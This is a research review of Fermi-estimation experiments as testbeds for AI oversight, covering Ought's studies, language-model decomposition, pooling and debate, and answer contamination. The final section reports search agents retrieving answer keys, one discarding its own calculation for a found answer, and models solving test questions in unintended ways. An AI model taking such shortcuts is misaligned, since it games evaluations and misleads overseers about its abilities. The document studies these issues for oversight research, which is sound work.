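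Participants used a web app called ThinkAgain, in which Ought gave them feedback on their accuracy and calibration. They entered the probability that a statement was true. A typical statement was that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, though some involved the product of two unrelated quantities. Participants had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

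The Fermi data consist of 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 questions. A third of the judgments are slow judgments, about 2.6 per question. The median participant answered five questions. Evans and colleagues first tried paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but struggled to design a payment scheme that encouraged honest effort. For the main experiment, they recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to improve their probabilistic judgments.

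Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, not an estimate of a quantity such as the whale's weight, so the experiment has no log errors. Evans and colleagues used squared error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Answering 50 per cent always gives an error of 0.25. Answering 90 per cent gives 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

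Under squared error, people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Squared error also prevents any single answer from dominating the average, which an estimate that is off by 142 orders of magnitude (OOM) can do. The same score works for political statements too.

The disadvantage is that an experimenter can't work out someone's estimate from a probability alone. Suppose someone's belief about the whale's weight follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and she gives an 84 per cent probability that the weight is below 50,000 kg. Her median estimate is then one standard deviation below 50,000 kg, which is a factor of 1.3 if her standard deviation is 0.1 OOM, but a factor of 10 if it is 1 OOM.

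The difficulty of a comparison also depends on the threshold. An estimate within a factor of 2 is good for a Fermi problem, but it doesn't help much if the threshold is 10 per cent above the true value. An estimate that is off by a factor of 100 can still lead to a perfect score if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true value.

### How much the extra time helped

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. They charted the errors at different time limits without listing the averages, but one of their baselines gives the average for slow judgments. This baseline is a hypothetical "clairvoyant" model that predicts everyone will give the true answer with full confidence. Its prediction error therefore equals the participants' squared error, which was 0.216 for Fermi questions and 0.242 for political statements.

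An error of 0.216 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. Another baseline helps explain why. The average squared distance between people's slow judgments and 50 per cent was 0.138. Together the two figures give the average probability that people assigned to the correct answer:

0.5 + (0.25 + 0.138 − 0.216) = 0.67

People knew something about the answers but were too confident. If everyone had moved their probabilities 38 per cent of the way towards 50 per cent, their squared error would have fallen from 0.216 to about 0.196.

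The Mechanical Turk pilot, which Evans presented at a 2017 workshop in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, provides clearer figures for the effect of time. The pilot recruited 250 people for each task and used 500 questions. Participants answered each Fermi question after a total of 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds. The mean of the quickest judgments was correct for 59 per cent of Fermi questions, and the mean of the slowest for 79 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would have been correct for 51 per cent. For political statements, accuracy rose from 56 to 65 per cent.

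These figures probably overstate how much a typical person improved. Each Fermi question had about 11 participants, and averaging their judgments removes some individual errors. Only people who got at least 70 per cent of the first ten questions right could continue, so the better participants supplied more of the data. Measured by squared error, only the more accurate participants improved with time. Most people used much less time than they had, and their answers shifted from mostly 50 per cent to mostly 0 or 100 per cent.

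None of this measures how much decomposition helps. Participants could split a question in their heads, but the researchers didn't ask them to, and no comparison group spent the same amount of time without splitting. As in Salikutluk and Jäkel's study, the slower answers may have been better simply because people had more time.

### What the prediction algorithms achieved

Several of the algorithms use collaborative filtering, which film services use to predict a person's rating from the ratings of similar people. Evans and colleagues removed many of the slow judgments from the training data to imitate a project that could collect only a few. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgments on Fermi questions, so lower numbers are better.

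| Method | All slow judgments in the training data | 10% kept | 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering by matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering by nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural, with judgments changing linearly over time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
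| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Average response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The regression model reduced the error from 0.138 to 0.098 with all the slow judgments, and to 0.114 with only 3 per cent of them, which is 60 per cent of the full improvement. This is some support for the original idea. But the model did not use the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering. The neural methods, which learned a profile of each person and each question, did barely better than predicting 50 per cent every time.

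Two members of the team, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, also tried to predict the slow judgments by hand. Ought reported that they found it very hard and did about as well as simple models. This suggests the algorithms weren't missing patterns that a person could easily see.

### What went wrong, and advice for a better dataset

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. The first of their three main reasons was that the fast and slow judgments were too similar. They recommended a task that requires more thought and research, and in which a little extra work makes the answer a little better. In Fermi problems, a little extra work doesn't always improve the answer. Someone who has estimated the number of pianos in Chicago but not how many a tuner can service may be no closer to knowing the number of tuners.

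The researchers also couldn't tell real differences in accuracy between participants from noise. They ranked participants on a random half of the data and checked their performance on the other half. The results were compatible with the best two-thirds of participants all being equally accurate. Five questions per person are too few to measure skill, because someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will get three or fewer right about 47 per cent of the time, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time will get at least four right about 34 per cent of the time. Evans and colleagues recommended collecting much more data from each person, adding practice questions and making the questions less ambiguous.

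The answer format made this problem worse. Participants chose from 20 probabilities, and many questions were either so easy that people answered with 95 to 100 per cent confidence or so hard that they stayed at 50 to 55 per cent. Evans and colleagues suggested richer responses, such as a number, a choice among many categories or a written review. For Fermi questions, the obvious change would be to ask for the estimate itself, which would let researchers calculate log errors.

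Finally, the algorithms couldn't exploit differences between questions, although some were clearly much harder than others. Evans and colleagues tried language models, but they had fewer than 2,500 questions and found it difficult to train the models without overfitting (fitting quirks of the training data that don't apply elsewhere). They suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick judgments, or choosing a task better suited to the language models of the time. This part of the diagnosis is dated, since current language models can probably answer many of the questions.

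A further suggestion, recording the steps people take, would help research on decomposition by showing which trees they used. Another, asking for subjective judgments such as how useful a researcher finds a paper, would suit the prediction project but leave an oversight experiment without a reference answer. Evans and colleagues tried collecting such judgments about machine-learning papers but didn't get enough data from volunteers.

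Ought thought the project had produced "relatively little scientific gain" for the effort, which included about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. It decided to pause this work until it could use data from its own factored cognition experiments, because lessons from Fermi questions and political statements might not apply to the setting it cared about most. It later discontinued ThinkAgain, but a public code repository, also called *Predicting Slow Judgments*, contains the questions, people's responses and a script for generating more Fermi questions.

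### The tasks in Ought's factored cognition experiments

Ought's main factored cognition experiments with people didn't use Fermi problems. Its late-2018 experiments included the SAT reading questions and mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each participant worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. After 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, the groups had solved four. Ought found these failures hard to interpret because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either.

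In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up tasks to complete them to having people split up the work of judging others' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, and if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work in small steps. Splitting any interesting task had also required extremely large trees of subtasks. Judging answers also gives a machine-learning system a measure of better and worse behaviour, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

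The new experiments used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was describing the reviewer's opinion correctly. Both experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge then decided between the experts' answers to each one. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree of questions was still unfinished after 22 participants had worked on it for more than two months and through 42 sub-questions.

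Ought did use Fermi problems in a machine-learning project it ran alongside these experiments. It began compiling its own estimation questions and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break them into steps as people had. One breakdown estimated the number of cells in an adult frog of a certain species by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's predictions matched the human steps 15 per cent of the time, which Ought called weak initial evidence that this kind of training might be promising. The measure was strict, since a different breakdown can be equally valid.

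### The movie-review arguments

The last of these experiments, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used film reviews by Roger Ebert. Ought (2020) had an expert read a review and write a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, given the evidence. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

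| What the judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, sub-claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Seeing some evidence helped, but the extra layer of sub-claims made no clear difference. In the published counts, 34 classifications were correct with sub-claims and 33 without. Ought chose the thresholds for accepting a step after seeing the data. With two other threshold settings, the accuracy of the full arguments was 59 and 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and often failed to notice that important evidence was missing.

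Under the pass-or-fail rule, an argument fails if judges recognise even one step as bad. This is an advantage over scoring only the final answer to a Fermi problem, where errors in two leaves of the estimation tree can cancel and produce a good score. However, the correct verdict on a film review was itself an expert's opinion, and Ought found that some of the supposedly true or false claims were ambiguous.

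Ought doesn't appear to have published a reason for using or avoiding Fermi problems in its factored cognition experiments with people. Its 2018 criteria favoured them, but those criteria were for a project about prediction. The closest it came to an objection was a general remark that researchers learn little from watching people split a question that clearly can be split. In its reading experiments, Ought had well-informed participants answer such sub-questions directly so that the others could spend their time on harder ones. After the film reviews, it suggested starting with something simpler, "such as judging arguments about arithmetic", and Fermi problems would fit that description quite well. But Ought then turned to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

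## How language models do when they split, pool or debate estimates

Ought's GPT-2 project tested whether a language model could copy the way people split estimation questions. In other experiments, which tested how good models' estimates are, splitting a question helped most when someone else supplied the values at the leaves. When models had to supply those values themselves, the gains were small or uncertain, and in one experiment the estimates became much worse. Pooling many answers from one model also improved estimates little on most Fermi problems, because a model's answers to a given question tend to be wrong in the same direction.

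### With and without the facts

In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model T5 to answer REALFP questions either by giving a number directly or by writing a program that a computer ran to get the number. They trained three versions, on real questions, synthetic questions or both. The table gives the best average fp-score that any version achieved.

| What the model received | Direct answer | Written program |
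|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| The question and 20 facts, many of them irrelevant | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| The question and only the relevant facts | 0.18 | 0.36 |

When the model was given the relevant facts, which contain the leaf values, it only had to work out how to combine them, and the computer did the arithmetic. Programs then scored twice as high as direct answers. Without the facts, the model also had to supply the leaf values, and programs scored lower than direct answers, which scored only 0.11 to 0.13. This is what one would expect if splitting helps only when the errors in the leaves are small enough.

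Both differences are probably smaller than they look. The annotators chose facts that led their own program to the reference answer, so a model could get full marks by rebuilding that program, even if a fact was wrong. Without the facts, many programs scored zero because they didn't run. In the version that scored 0.08, only 54 per cent ran, and those averaged 0.15 (0.08 ÷ 0.54), slightly above the 0.13 for direct answers. But the model may have written working programs mainly for the easier questions.

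A stronger model showed the same dependence on facts. In *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse*, Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5 Turbo five worked examples and had it write programs. It scored 0.52 with the relevant facts, 0.32 when irrelevant ones were mixed in and 0.23 with only the question, which is about what answering 1,000 every time would score. Broken programs again explain part of the drop, since 70 per cent ran when the model had the relevant facts and 58 per cent when it had none. But among programs that ran, the average score was 0.74 with the relevant facts and 0.40 without any, so most of the gap remains.

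### Asking models to split the question themselves

Newer models can split a question when told to, without any training on Fermi problems. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) gave three models 556 REALFP questions and no facts. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the others, it first wrote itself a prompt that stated the goal and listed sub-tasks, then used that prompt to answer. The most detailed prompts also described how to evaluate the answer.

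| Model | Only the question | Goal and sub-tasks | Goal, sub-tasks and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.439 | 0.469 | 0.460 |

These models were far better than T5. GPT-4's best score corresponds to an average error of 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), counting any error above 3 OOM as 3. Giving models lists of sub-tasks raised scores by only 0.013 to 0.034, which is a reduction in error of 0.04 to 0.10 OOM, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains. A model that received only the question could also have split it unprompted, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of splitting.

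The published scores also appear inconsistent. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into 252 clear ones and 304 vaguer or more specific ones, and all three models did better on the clear ones. Without a list of sub-tasks, Llama 3 reportedly scored 0.546 on the clear questions and 0.439 on both the second group and the full set. These three numbers can't all be right. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the scores on the two groups imply overall scores 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the published ones, a discrepancy about as large as the gains from listing sub-tasks.

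Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a much larger experiment with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 REALFP questions before seeing any other answers. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 per cent of answers were within about a factor of 3 of the reference answer, and 30 to 63 per cent were off by more than a factor of 100.

The researchers first asked the models for an order-of-magnitude estimate with step-by-step reasoning. Partway through, they switched to a prompt that told the models to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, give each a value and a unit, and combine them. Across the six models tested with both prompts, the new one reduced the average error from 2.53 to 2.34 orders of magnitude (OOM), an improvement of 0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.24). Two of the weaker models, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.1 8B,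 improved by nearly 0.4 OOM. Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B improved by only 0.06, which could be chance.

This improvement is not a decomposition gain, because both prompts told the model to write its final number before its reasoning. Language models produce text in order, so a model that followed this format wrote the factors only to justify an estimate it had already given. The new prompt also warned models about dropping or adding a factor of ten, which may have helped by itself.

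### Varied templates and a calculator

In a planned comparison, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a five-model team one of five templates:

- Multiply a chain of factors, as in the new prompt.
- Start from a similar quantity of known size and adjust it by a ratio.
- Find a lower and an upper limit, and take their geometric middle.
- Write an equation that gives the right units, then fill in the numbers.
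- Label every quantity as known or bounded, and restructure the estimate to avoid any that are neither.

Using varied templates reduced the team's error by 0.104 orders of magnitude compared with giving every member the first one. The p-value was 0.022, but this was one of six planned comparisons, and the corrected p-value was 0.089. The gain was also not significant when the team's answer was the median instead of the geometric mean. The comparison tests whether variety helps, and even a solid result would be little evidence about splitting. The model already had to give a chain of factors in the baseline, and the template based on a similar quantity included an instruction not to list any.

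In another condition, the model listed its factors and a calculator multiplied them, so the answer depended on the split and arithmetic mistakes were ruled out. The error of three-member teams rose by 0.540 orders of magnitude (interval 0.363 to 0.720), and the increase remained significant after correction. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that correct arithmetic doesn't help when the factors are wrong, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuition. The error formula for trees supports this. If five independent factors are each typically off tenfold, their product is typically off about 170-fold. A direct guess doesn't accumulate errors this way. It may also stay within a plausible range, while a calculator returns the product of the factors even if it is implausible.

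If the models kept to the format, the baseline number came before any factors and the calculator's number came entirely from them. In that case, this is the closest the study comes to comparing direct estimates with split ones, and the split ones were worse by more than half an order of magnitude. The comparison isn't a fair test of splitting in general, however. The model could use only multiplication and division, so it couldn't split a quantity into two groups and add them, and it couldn't reject an absurd product and try again.

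The T5 results suggest that better leaf values would help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič added reference values to the calculator prompt, the error rose by a further 0.279 OOM. But every question came with the same list of constants, such as the world's population and the density of steel. A question about school water use needs the number of students in a school, which wasn't on the list. They didn't test looking up a value for each factor.

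The models were also poorly equipped to find good factors. Eleven of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it. They tested no frontier, closed or reasoning models. A model that can draft a tree, detect an implausible result and revise a leaf might do much better.

### Pooling answers from one model

A researcher can also ask a model the whole question many times and combine the answers. Chuang and colleagues tested this with ten models on their MARBLES questions about filling containers. They compared the single answer a model gives with randomness turned off with the median of 30 randomly sampled answers. The error in the table is the distance from the true value divided by the true value, averaged over 15 questions.

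| Model | Single answer | Median of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

For comparison, the median of the students' estimates had an error of 0.57. Most of the models improved enormously, but GPT-4 barely changed.

The median works well here because extreme answers barely affect it. When asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384. The largest came from a calculation that put the cup's volume at 3,844 cubic inches, about 266 times too large. The median was 81 and the true number was 62.

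The error measure exaggerates the benefit. Like percentage error, it penalises overestimates far more than underestimates, so a single answer of 73,384 would dominate the average. It also makes GPT-4's result look better than it is, since answering zero to every question would give the same error of 1.00.

Fortuna and Bertalanič pooled estimates on the same container questions but measured capped logarithmic error. Teams of 30 copies reduced the median model's error by 2.1 per cent, with the exception of gpt-oss-20b, whose error fell by 21.7 per cent. The study also sampled answers with less randomness, so the error measure may not fully explain why its results differ from the earlier ones.

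### The error that every answer shares

On REALFP, pooling 30 answers reduced a model's error by a median of 1.7 per cent and never by more than 5.4 per cent. To explain why, Fortuna and Bertalanič divide the log error of each answer into three terms:

log error = overall bias + question error + remainder

The overall bias is the model's average error across all questions. The question error is the difference between its average error on one question and that bias. The remainder is how far a single answer lies from the model's average answer to that question. Each model answered each question about 350 times in the full runs, so these averages are quite precise.

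Suppose a model answers the piano tuner question five times, giving 30, 35, 35, 35 and 40, and the reference answer is 350. The geometric mean is about 35, ten times too low, and every answer shares that error. The individual answers differ from the mean by at most 0.07 orders of magnitude. Asking the model another thousand times would measure its average more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 350.

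Let A be the variance of the question errors and B the average variance of the remainders within a question. For a team of N answers combined by their geometric mean:

mean squared error = bias² + A + B ÷ N

Only the last term shrinks as the team grows. In the median model, A made up 0.906 of the total variance, A + B, so thirty answers were equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent ones.

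Fortuna and Bertalanič also simulated pooling without shared error. They kept the size of each estimate's error but made the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. Teams of 30 would then have reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent. The real teams achieved a median of 2.2 per cent of that reduction.

Team members didn't influence one another in this part of the experiment, and their remainders were almost uncorrelated. Making the sampling more random therefore had little effect on the team's error. In four models, raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the team's error by at most about 1 per cent.

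Part of the shared error comes from the models' tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. In the median model, the switch came at about 2 million. But a straight-line fit to this trend explained only 17 per cent of the variance in question errors. According to the answer-key audit, faulty reference answers aren't the main cause either. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, or the questions may be misleading. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

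Using different models helps somewhat. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than teams of copies of a single model did on average, but it was no better than copies of the best of the five. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared 4,928 mixtures, and none significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model when answers were combined by the geometric mean. Different models' errors on the same question were also correlated, at 0.60 to 0.69 even after removing the trend with size.

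One can correct a shared bias if the answers to similar questions are known. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a simple correction to nine-tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest, teams of 30 had a median of 4.3 per cent less error than a single answer, compared with 1.5 per cent without the correction. The correction removed the overall bias but left A almost unchanged. It uses the size of the estimate, so it can't identify which particular questions the model has misunderstood.

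Shared error is a problem for an overseer who uses many copies of one model as bounded workers, because asking several copies about the same leaf removes only the error they don't share. The 91 per cent share applies to answers to whole questions, though, and could be much lower for leaves. If models overestimate small quantities at the leaves too, their errors would tend to point upwards, since most leaves are below 2 million, and would build up when the tree multiplies them.

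### Confidence ranges that are too narrow

Agreement between copies doesn't reveal a shared error, but the model's own stated uncertainty might. Epstein and colleagues tested this on 500 Science Olympiad questions with small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The ranges were far too narrow, and asking for more confidence hardly changed how often they contained the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

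| Confidence requested | Share of stated ranges containing the answer | Share using the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The last column uses a different method. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so one can read its probabilities for different powers of ten instead of asking it for a range. The ranges obtained this way were still too narrow at 95 and 99 per cent, but much less so. The other two companies' services didn't provide the probabilities in enough detail to use this method.

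Epstein and colleagues hypothesise that a model ignores the extremes of the range of values it should consider plausible. This would explain why coverage stays around 60 per cent regardless of the confidence requested.

They also corrected the ranges using another 500 questions with known answers. For each one, they measured how far the answer lay outside the stated range. They then widened every new range at both ends by a distance that would have covered the required share of the earlier answers. Coverage rose to almost exactly the requested level. At 99 per cent confidence, the average Winkler score, which penalises both wide ranges and misses, fell by 59 per cent.

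The correction would be less useful for deciding which leaf of a tree to split next. It widens every range by the same amount, so the leaf with the widest range stays the widest. If a model is badly wrong about a leaf but gives it a narrow range, that leaf will still look safe. The correction also assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when an overseer moves from questions with known answers to harder ones without known answers.

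### Letting copies read one another's answers

In what Fortuna and Bertalanič call debate, several copies of a model first answer alone. In two further rounds, each copy sees its teammates' answers and the beginning of their explanations, and can revise its own answer. The table gives results for teams of five, averaged over the 15 models. Disagreement is the width of the middle half of a team's answers on a typical question.

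| | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2.281 OOM | – |
| Five answers before debate | 2.251 OOM | 0.211 OOM |
| Five answers after debate | 2.233 OOM | 0.014 OOM |

Disagreement among the five copies of a model fell by 93 per cent after debate. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies finished with exactly the same number on at least half the questions. But A, the variance of the errors the copies shared, changed by less than 1 per cent in the median model. The whole procedure generated 15 answers, and its error was 2.1 per cent lower than that of a single answer. Debate made the five copies more accurate as a team for eight models and less accurate for four.

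Even this small gain may not come from the exchange. In a separate set of runs, copies revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and their error fell by 0.029 OOM, compared with 0.021 OOM for copies that saw teammates' answers. The difference was within the range of chance. Seeing other answers did cause the agreement, though, because copies that revised alone disagreed more afterwards than before.

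For human estimators, MacGregor and Armstrong recommended choosing the method whose answers vary less. Applying that advice to language models would be dangerous, because a team of models that has debated looks much more certain than one that hasn't, but is almost as wrong.

In these experiments, the program that passed answers between copies misread some numbers written as a coefficient times a power of ten. In 22.5 per cent of the single-model teams, at least one copy received a number its teammate hadn't written. Without those teams, the gain was almost the same, at 2.2 per cent. The fault affected 32.6 per cent of the teams that mixed different models. Across all the mixed teams, debate appeared to increase the error by 0.088 OOM. Without the affected teams, the increase was only 0.012 OOM and no longer significant, so Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate between different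 models.

In this procedure, the copies revise their answers cooperatively, as peers. Unlike in the debate proposed for AI oversight, they aren't assigned opposing answers or rewarded for exposing a mistake, and no judge decides the outcome. In the later runs, they were told to look for errors only in their own work.

The six studies of language models described here don't test judged debate or iterated amplification. None had a judge, and none gave the leaves of a tree to separate copies of a model that couldn't see the rest, as iterated amplification would. All six also used older or smaller models, so they don't show how well the strongest reasoning models of 2026 estimate or split problems.

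In a judged debate about a Fermi problem, the tree could help the judge find one factor to examine instead of the whole estimate. Suppose two debaters accept the same four factors to multiply but give answers ten times apart. Their disagreements about the factors must add up to 1 OOM, so they differ on at least one factor by 0.25 OOM (about 1.8 times) or more. The experimenter would probably have to assign the two sides, because the shared errors suggest that two copies that chose their own sides would often start with nearly the same wrong answer.

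## Answers that can be looked up

Experiments on decomposition use an accurate final number as evidence that the workers split the question well. This only makes sense if the workers calculated the number from their answers to the subquestions. A worker who can find the answer to the main question may copy it instead, and then an accurate result is evidence that the worker can look up answers. That skill would be little help with the tasks that overseers worry about, because nobody has written down the answers to those.

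An answer can reach a worker in several ways:

- A person searches the web for the answer to the main question.
- A language model has memorised the question and its answer from its training data.
- A model with web access finds a copy of the question set, including the answers.
- A worker looks up one leaf, such as Chicago's population, and estimates the rest.

Looking up a leaf may be legitimate. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" when an AI agent solves a test with information beyond what the designers intended and what the real setting would offer. A real overseer can look up the population of Chicago, so a worker in an experiment may too. Lookups become a problem when one leaf contains most of the answer, even if the tree is valid. For example, someone could find a published figure for the number of piano tuners in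 the United States and multiply it by Chicago's share of the population.

### People with a search engine

Evans and colleagues banned searching in their 2018 experiment because it would "trivialize the task". Some of the statements concerned a single recorded fact, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They allowed searches for the political statements, where gathering evidence was part of the task.

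A ban is hard to enforce online. In the pilot with paid workers, the researchers struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged people both from entering 50 per cent every time to save effort and from looking up the answers. These aims conflict because a bonus for accuracy encourages cheating as well as effort, while a flat fee encourages neither. The volunteers in the main experiment wanted to improve their own judgment, so they had little to gain from cheating.

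Cheating could also have been mistaken for the benefit of careful thought. A search takes longer than the 5 seconds allowed for the quickest answers in the pilot, but much less than the 320 seconds allowed for the slowest. Some of the rise in accuracy between the two may therefore have come from searching, and a list of probabilities isn't enough to work out how much.

### Questions and answers in the training data

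Kalyan and colleagues put the REALFP questions on GitHub with their answers and solution programs. The Science Olympiad collection is there too, and Epstein and colleagues printed four of its questions with the answers, adding another copy that future models could train on. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a web page, reports a test in which a recent model answers the public questions and shows its reasoning. But a model that has memorized an answer can also write a plausible derivation of it, so a high score would not show whether the model estimated the answers or recalled them.

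*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to answers raises a score. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values, and nobody could work out the right value from the task itself. One copy of each model trained on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Without exposure, the models scored about 25 per cent, which is chance. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. That is a modest gain, given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data.

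The effect of a leaked test depends heavily on how often it appears in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, varied the number of copies of a mathematics test, and Singh describes the result as a dose-response pattern. *The Contamination Paradox* notes that leaked tests can have little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as frontier models are. The famous Fermi problems are the riskiest because many web pages contain worked solutions to problems like the piano tuner one, while the answer to an obscure Science Olympiad question may appear on only a few.

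Researchers can also test models directly for signs of memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in. The test flagged an average of 72.5 per cent of questions across six models. That figure may be too high, because the test counts partial matches. A model that has learned how examiners write wrong answers could produce these without having been trained on the question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6 per cent, but no exact matches on a companion test.

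An experimenter could adapt the method to Fermi problems by hiding arbitrary numbers in a question and asking a model to fill them in. One Science Olympiad question specifies soup cans with a radius of 2 inches and a height of 6 inches, much larger than ordinary soup cans. A model that fills in both numbers correctly has probably seen the question.

Apparently no one has published a test of whether models have memorised the answers to public Fermi questions. Indirect evidence suggests that the smaller models mostly haven't. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 models on REALFP, and no model had more than 34 per cent of its answers within about a factor of 3 of the reference answer, so correct recall can explain at most that share of any model's answers. The strongest models of 2026 could be different, because larger models memorise more.

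*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) checked for memorisation in a related set of questions, about statistics of real populations. If a model had memorised a question, the wording should be predictable to the model and its score should be high, so memorisation should produce a negative correlation between unpredictable wording and high scores. The paper found no positive correlation and reported this as a lack of evidence for memorisation, but that result doesn't rule out memorisation.

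Oddities in an answer key can reveal that a model has memorised it. The REALFP answer for a school's weekly water use is 65,016 litres, and a model that gives exactly that number from the question alone has almost certainly seen it. A model that repeats the Science Olympiad key's apparent mistake about pennies covering Pennsylvania may have memorised the key or made the same mistake independently, but many such matches would be hard to explain without memorisation.

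### Agents that find the answer key

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three commercial search agents. The agents found copies of the dataset, with answers, while working on about 3 per cent of the 2,500 expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In one case, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted the copies, accuracy on the affected questions across three tests fell by about 15 per cent.

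Answers also turn up on forums and exam-preparation sites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for leaks across the whole web and found that an agent had retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam set. The agent's provisional prediction was right 19 per cent of the time immediately before it retrieved an answer and 79 per cent of the time one step later.

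An agent that finds an answer may not have needed it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, yet it scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without. Anthropic flagged 11 questions on BrowseComp, a test of web research, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still got eight of them right. In the same kind of rerun by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only five of 11 right. To find out how much a leak mattered, an experimenter has to run the questions again without it.

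### How leaks distort the decomposition gain

Leaked answers can make splitting questions look better or worse than it is, depending on who has access to them. Suppose direct estimates are off by an average of 1.00 order of magnitude and split estimates by 0.80. Suppose also that workers with access find the exact answer to a random 30 per cent of questions.

| Who can find the answer | Direct error | Split error | Apparent gain |
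|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both groups | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Only workers who split | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Only workers who estimate directly | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

An agent that splits a question and runs ten searches has more chances to find the answer than one that runs a single search, which would inflate the measured gain from decomposition. In true factored cognition, leaked answers would tend to hide a real gain, because the worker who estimates directly sees the main question and can copy the answer. A worker who sees only "What share of families own a piano?" can't search for the number of tuners or recall it. If a program does the arithmetic, the person who designs the tree can use a known answer only by choosing sub-questions likely to lead to it.

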